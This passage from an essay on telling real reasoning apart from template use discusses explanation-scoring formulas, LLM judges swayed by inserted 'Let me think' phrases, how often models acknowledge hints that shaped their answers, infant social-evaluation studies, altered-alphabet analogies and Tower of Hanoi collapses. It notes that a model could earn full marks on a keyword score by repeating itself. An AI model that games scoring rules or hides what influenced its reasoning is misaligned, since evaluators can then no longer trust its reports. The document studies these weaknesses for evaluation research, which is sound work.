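"The larger number is 3.62 because 3.62 is the larger number. Therefore the larger number is 3.62."

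The explanation uses three of the four keywords (number, larger, 3.7 and 3.62) and contains the pupil's answer. Its sentences share five of their seven different words, and it includes both "because" and "therefore". It scores 5 out of 5, although it is circular and the answer is wrong. The formula checks for the answer the solver gave, whether or not it is correct.

Another pupil correctly answers 3.7 and writes, "3.7 has seven tenths. The other has six." The explanation repeats only one keyword in four, its two sentences share only the word "has", and it has no connecting word. It scores 2: the basic point, plus one for containing the answer.

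A small Qwen model averaged 4.32 on this scale, which is weak evidence of how it reached its answers. Sahoo and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.83 between the scores and people's judgements of 200 explanations. But those people judged how faithful the explanations seemed, and they may have responded to the same features as the scoring method. The score might still help identify incoherent text, but it would be a poor training target because a model could get full marks by repeating itself.

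### How far to trust model judges

Phrases that suggest reasoning can mislead language models when they judge answers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, asked 17 language models to choose the better of two answers. Inserting phrases such as "wait wait" or "Let me think" between the answers reduced accuracy by up to 15% on the most affected sets of questions.

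In this experiment, the wrong answer always came second, directly after the phrase. The models may have treated the phrase as the start of a correction, or it may have interrupted the text in a way that made them favour whatever came next. Putting the right answer second in half of the trials would have shown whether the phrase made the models less accurate as judges or just made them favour the second answer.

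In another experiment, Wang and colleagues did vary the order and added an argument for the wrong answer at the end. A brief endorsement, such as a claim that most experts agree, misled judges more than a longer imitation of reasoning. But an appeal to experts is a kind of evidence, so a judge that follows it may be responding to more than the appearance of reasoning.

One safeguard is to require the judge to give the right reason for its verdict. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to review answers that cited internet standards. Of these answers, 48 cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The table shows how often they objected to these 48 answers, how often they gave the right reason, and how often they objected to 48 correct answers that cited the replacement.

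| Judge | Out-of-date citation, any objection | Out-of-date citation, right reason | Correct citation, any objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 |

Counting only objections that gave the right reason barely changed the number of errors the judges caught. It greatly reduced the number of false alarms on correct answers, because Gemini and Claude never objected to those answers on the grounds that the cited document was out of date or not yet published, and GPT-5.5 did so only once. Counting every objection as a false alarm would make the judges seem much worse at checking dates than they were.

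*RTLReviewBench* (2026) also found that correct verdicts usually came with correct reasons. When models reviewed hardware code and rightly called it faulty, 94% of their explanations identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained only 41% of the faulty modules. The grading models favoured explanations from their own developer's models by up to 9 points, so the researchers used judges from different developers and had a person check every explanation labelled spurious.

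Judges can also rely too heavily on reference material. Shah and colleagues gave their judges a record of which documents were still in force and deliberately left out half of the replacements. Of the 24 errors affected, Gemini caught 23 without the record and 1 with it, while GPT-5.5 caught 23 without it and 9 with it. Both judges still had the texts they had used to catch the errors. When the researchers warned them that the record was incomplete, Gemini caught 22 and GPT-5.5 caught 23. A model that grades reasoning against a reference solution may have the same weakness, and an investigator can test for it by putting a mistake in the reference.

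### What agreement between measures adds

These problems don't make fidelity measures useless, because measures with different weaknesses can support one another. Suppose that a test gives a positive result for 80% of solvers who use the rule and 30% of those who use a template. If the two kinds of solver are equally common, a positive result raises the probability that a solver uses the rule from 50% to 73%. Three positive results from such tests raise it to 95% if their errors are independent. If all three tests respond to the same feature, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 73%. (These figures are invented.)

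Keyword scores, expert ratings and model judgments are all based on the same text, so a fluent justification written after the fact could skew all three. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the text shows how the answer was reached. A solver's choices on diagnostic items don't depend on the text, so agreement between those choices and a judge's assessment is more informative.

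Choices, stated rules and interventions also provide different information. Many rules usually fit a solver's choices, but a stated rule singles out one of them and predicts answers to new items. An intervention can then test the prediction. When Gemini stated that it had sorted shapes by colour code in a ConceptARC puzzle, an investigator could have swapped the codes and asked again. If the new answer matched what sorting by code predicts, the model would be unlikely to have made up the rule. If swapping the codes did not affect the answer, the rule would probably not describe how the model solved the puzzle.

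Even a successful prediction would not show that the model used the written statement to reach its answer. An investigator could test this by editing the statement, for example by reversing the sorting order, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

Comparing a model's results on different tests can also prevent hasty labels. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of the hints that influenced it, the second-highest rate among Young's twelve models. But when Basu and Chakraborty deleted steps from its reasoning, its answer changed only 0.3% of the time on reviews and 10.9% on mathematics. MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged a smaller share of hints (73.1%), but deletions changed its answers more often (37.1% and 28.4%). The two studies used different questions, which may partly explain why the models' order reversed. The results are also compatible, since a model can readily mention a hint and still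 write more steps than it needs.

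## Accuracy gaps read as reasoning gaps

The invented solver lost 28 points on unfamiliar material but used the rule equally often on both versions. Researchers often attribute such a gap between scores to a difference in reasoning. The same problem arises in three published disputes. One concerns infants, who cannot state a rule or write out their steps, so the investigator has only their choices as evidence.

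### Infants and the bouncing climber

In Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's hill experiment, nearly all the infants reached for the puppet that had pushed a climber up rather than the one that had pushed it down. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007) reports that infants of 6 and 10 months also preferred the helper to a neutral puppet, and the neutral puppet to the hinderer. The team concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties, and took this as support for the view that such judgement is a biological adaptation.

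In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed that infants liked seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill and disliked seeing it collide with another puppet. The helper's scene had both events, the hinderer's had only the collision, and the neutral puppet's had neither. If the bounce outweighs the collision, an infant who goes by these events alone will rank the puppets as helper, neutral, hinderer. An infant who values helping would rank them the same way, so the original comparisons could not distinguish between the two explanations.

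The original control experiment also couldn't separate the climber's goal from its bounce. It replaced the climber with an eyeless block, and infants then chose equally between the puppet that pushed the block up and the one that pushed it down. This counts against a simple liking for upward movement. But the block never moved on its own, so removing the goal also removed the bounce.

Scarf and colleagues therefore varied the bounce. When they left it out, 7 of 8 infants chose a neutral puppet over the helper. They then showed three groups of 16 infants scenes in which the climber bounced after being helped, after being hindered, or both times. In these groups, 12, 4 and 8 infants chose the helper, respectively. The groups are small, and 12 out of 16 reaches the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. Comparing the first two groups gives firmer evidence, since a difference that large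 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

The original team replied that the new scenes obscured what the climber wanted. The climber's pupils were fixed pointing uphill in the 2007 scenes but loose in the new ones, so they often pointed downhill on the slope. The new climber also moved at a steady speed instead of appearing to struggle, and it kept rising between the helper's pushes. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) used recorded scenes to test the point about the eyes. The table compares her results with the earlier ones.

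| Scenes | Predicted choice if infants like bouncing | Predicted choice if infants value help towards a visible goal | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues, bounce after helping | Helper | No preference | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues, bounce after hindering | Hinderer | No preference | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues, bounce after both | No preference | No preference | 8 of 16 |
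| Hamlin, 2007 videos | Helper | Helper | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, videos from the 2012 study | Helper | No preference | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, eyes uphill, no bounce | No preference | Helper | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, loose eyes, bounce after helping | Helper | No preference | 12 of 25 |

Hamlin concludes that infants evaluate the puppets socially. Her own four results fit that account, but the first two rows don't. The original team had suggested that infants who see no goal might respond to the bounce instead, which would explain those rows. If so, the infants in the fifth and seventh rows should also have preferred the helper, but they showed no preference. Neither account fits all seven results, with or without this addition.

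The first and fifth rows are especially hard to reconcile, because nearly identical scenes produced different results. Scarf and colleagues used a live stage and tested infants of about 10 months, while Hamlin used a television and tested infants from 6 to 11 months. In the videos available to Hamlin, the helper was always a red triangle, so a dislike of its colour or shape could have lowered its score. Whatever the reason, results differed between the two laboratories by about as much as they did between the conditions being compared.

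*Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023) points out that infants may also take the bounce as a sign of happiness and prefer whoever seems to have caused it. This explanation predicts the same choices as a liking for bouncing, but it is hardly the "simple association" Scarf and colleagues had in mind, since the infant would be responding to the climber's feelings.

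Larger studies have since cast doubt on the original preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020) reported that 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, although Hamlin had advised on the procedure. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication by 37 laboratories, included 567 infants. About 49% of those who saw the social scenes chose the helper. When an inanimate object replaced the climber, about 56% chose the puppet that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

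Infants may still prefer helpers in other situations. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used scenes in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. Infants watching over a video call looked more at the helper, but their preference became unreliable once a puppet acted out of character a single time. Woo and colleagues acknowledge the failed replications but still consider the overall preference robust, because it appears in meta-analyses and across many kinds of scene. That variety makes any one accidental feature a less likely explanation, unless every scene contains a more pleasant event on the helper's side. Scarf and colleagues suspected that two of the other scenes did.

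The argument about bouncing and eyes in the hill scenes now matters less than it seemed to in 2015. If infants in general have no preference in those scenes, we don't need a moral sense or a liking for bouncing to explain one.

### Letter strings in an unfamiliar alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, did about as well as university students, or better, on most of the analogy problems they tested, including ones like this. The model had seen no worked examples, and they concluded that a general capacity for analogy had emerged in it.

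Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material. For *Response* (2023), they widened the steps between letters and invented new alphabets, which they printed in the question. People still did well, while GPT-3 failed even on simple variants. Hodel and West took this gap as a sign that the original results might not show reasoning without examples. They used the human scores mainly to check that the new problems were sound.

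An altered alphabet produces diagnostic items only if the alteration affects the answer. Suppose the alphabet is normal except that m and t have swapped places. It contains 22 runs of four neighbouring letters that are followed by another letter. A solver who ignores the printed order and gives the letter that comes next in the ordinary alphabet will be right for 18 of the 22, or 82%. In a fully shuffled alphabet, the same solver will hardly ever be right. Accuracy should therefore fall as more letters move, even though the solver's method stays the same.

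The drop may also have another cause. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered problems depend on counting, which language models did badly. A model can produce the letter after l in the ordinary alphabet by repeating a familiar sequence, but in a printed list it has to find the letter's position and count from there. A person can do this by running a finger along the list.

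Suppose a solver scores close to 100% on the ordinary alphabet and 40% on an unfamiliar one where the template is always wrong. This drop of about 60 points is consistent with different values of q. The solver may have used the printed order on 40% of the items and the ordinary alphabet on the rest, in which case q is 0.4. Or it may have used the printed order on every item but miscounted on 60% of them, in which case q is 1.

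The wrong answers could help to tell these apart. Take an invented alphabet of ten letters in this order:

h c k a f r d m b p

If h c k changes to h c f, what should a f r change to?

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| a f m | Moves the last letter two places along the printed alphabet |
| a f t | Moves it two places along the ordinary alphabet |
| a f d or a f b | Uses the printed alphabet but miscounts by one |
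| a f f | Replaces the last letter with f, as in the example |

A solver who repeatedly gives the second answer has a problem with the rule, while one who gives the third kind has trouble applying it. The fourth answer is harder to classify because its rule, "replace the last letter with f", fits the only example. That makes the rule unintended but not incorrect.

Webb and colleagues tested their explanation on a newer model, GPT-4, by letting it write and run code. GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when a program did the counting. The model still had to decide what the program should compute, so this is good evidence that counting caused much of its difficulty. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3, the subject of the original claim, because GPT-3 may also have lacked the rule.

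Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell had also tested people and several GPT models on shuffled alphabets and on alphabets made of symbols. Their *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on simple problems people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell included *comprehension checks*, which test whether a solver understands the basics of the new alphabet, for instance by asking which letter comes next. A model that fails such a check can't use the alphabet, so its errors on the analogies show little about its ability to reason by analogy.

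Passing the check is less informative, because it requires a single lookup while an analogy may require several. If each lookup succeeds 95% of the time, five lookups will all succeed only 77% of the time, and at 90% this falls to 59%. An investigator could use the check to estimate the error rate per lookup, calculate the accuracy it predicts for the analogies, and see whether the model does worse.

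On more complex problems, where the solver had to combine several changes, the gap between people and models was smaller. Both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, which left less room for a drop, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the models had caught up.

Neither side has shown that its explanation covers the whole gap. The critics showed that success on the familiar alphabet did not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which matters to anyone who expected a general ability. But this failure need not mean that the models missed the analogy, as Webb and colleagues showed. A later model, GPT-5.2, was also sensitive to the choice of symbols, and did worse on the coloured-grid puzzles when other characters replaced the digits.

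### Puzzles that grow longer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used this and other puzzles to test models that reason at length before they answer. They report that the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

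*The Illusion of Thinking* interpreted the collapse in accuracy as a limit on reasoning. The models also wrote out less of their reasoning once the puzzles became too hard for them. The models had not generalised a simple recursive pattern, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes how the results came to be treated as evidence of a broader lack of robustness.

Critics found other explanations in the test items. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move, so each added disk doubled the length of the answer. At roughly ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, 12 disks would need about 41,000 tokens and 15 disks about 330,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Every other move shifts the smallest disk in a fixed direction, and between those moves there is only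 one legal way to move a different disk, so a solver who knows this pattern never has to search.

To test whether the required format had hidden an ability, the *Comment* asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* calls this test preliminary, but the result still shows less than the *Comment* claims, because many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could reproduce one from memory. A variant in which disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, or start in a random arrangement, would better test whether the model can work out a procedure.

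Shojaee and colleagues answer that output limits did not cause the failures. They dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the collapse began at around 100 to 200 moves, well within the limits. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. They also put the solution procedure in the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that discovering the procedure was not the main difficulty.

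An early mistake rules out the possibility that the model ran out of space for its answer, but it could still be an ordinary slip, and a single wrong move makes the whole answer count as a failure. The table shows how often a solver who knows the procedure would get every move right, given three fixed rates of slipping on a single move.

| Disks | Moves | 0.1% slips | 1% slips | 2.5% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
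| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% | 46% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% | 4% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

If a solver makes one slip per hundred moves, its accuracy falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. Accuracy should therefore fall steeply even if the solver understands the rule equally well and takes the same care over each move.

The position of the first error suggests this may not be the whole explanation. If a typical first error comes at move 40, the slip rate is around 2.5% per move, and the solver should finish only about half of the five-disk puzzles and a fifth of the six-disk ones. But the reported collapse began only at seven disks. The models seem to have slipped more often per move on the larger towers, perhaps because more disks are harder to track. This inference is rough because it relies on typical error positions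 and combines several models.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested the objection about output more directly by asking for the solution a few moves at a time. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, so Shojaee and colleagues were right at least that the demand for one long list can't be the only cause.

Their River Crossing puzzle had a more serious flaw. Actors, each paired with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which makes the crossing impossible for six or more pairs. Any solver would score zero on those puzzles however well it reasoned, even if it correctly replied that there was no solution.

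Removing these unsolvable puzzles doesn't remove all of the failures, because models had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes 11 crossings. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable puzzles, models handled more than 100 pairs, but puzzles of that size need a boat for at least four, which allows a simple solution. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until the last two pairs cross. Partners always stay together, so these moves can't break the rules. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but it is much easier to find than the 11-crossing solution for three pairs.

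The original test probably made models look worse at River Crossing than they were, and the re-test may have made them look better than they were. The evidence from the Tower of Hanoi points to a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, at least in models from 2025. Whether that counts as a weakness in reasoning depends on what one wants to know. The collapse matters to anyone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row, but a better way to test whether a model understands the puzzle is to ask it for the next move from positions throughout the solution.

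### How to read a gap

The earlier accuracy formula, A = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)c, has three quantities that can differ between conditions: how often the solver uses the rule (q), how often it makes a mistake when using the rule (e), and how often the template gives the right answer (c). A change in any one of them can produce the same accuracy gap. In this invented example, accuracy falls from 90% to 50% in every row.

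| What differs | Rule use, q | Slips, e | Template right, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items | 20% in both | 0% in both | 87.5%, then 37.5% |
| The execution | 100% in both | 10%, then 50% | Has no effect |
| The use of the rule | 90%, then 50% | 0% in both | 0% in both |

Only the last row describes a gap in rule use. To find out which row is closest to the truth, an investigator can first list the strategies a solver might plausibly use and work out what each would score in each condition, which requires no new data. For the hill scenes, this would have shown that a liking for bouncing, combined with a weaker dislike of collisions, predicted the same choices as valuing help in every comparison from 2007, including the control. If two strategies predict the same scores in every condition, the investigator cannot tell them apart without adding another condition.

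The next step is to compare the errors. Both gemma-3-27b and gpt-oss-20b were more accurate on the deontic rules, but their card choices showed that one matched less on those rules and the other matched more. Errors are most useful when there are many possible wrong answers, as with the letter strings. An infant choosing between two puppets has only one way to depart from the prediction, so the investigator has to vary the scenes instead. In a long solution, the place of the first error and the kind of error matter more than the final mark.

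The items also need checking. A puzzle's designer can often use exhaustive search to test whether it is solvable. River Crossing with six pairs has at most 8,192 arrangements, because each of the 12 people and the boat is on one bank or the other. A computer can go through them almost instantly.

It is harder to establish that two sets of items are equally demanding. Human scores help, but a change that is trivial for people may be difficult for a program, as with counting along a printed alphabet. A better check is to change the demand while keeping the rule the same. The investigator can supply a tool for counting, ask for one move instead of a thousand, or score the rule separately from the output. Scoring the rules separately showed that most of o3's drop in accuracy on pictures did not come from finding fewer rules.

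When samples are small, it is worth repeating the original comparison before doing any of this. Researchers spent more than a decade studying what infants saw in the hill scenes that might explain their preference, but the largest study found no preference.
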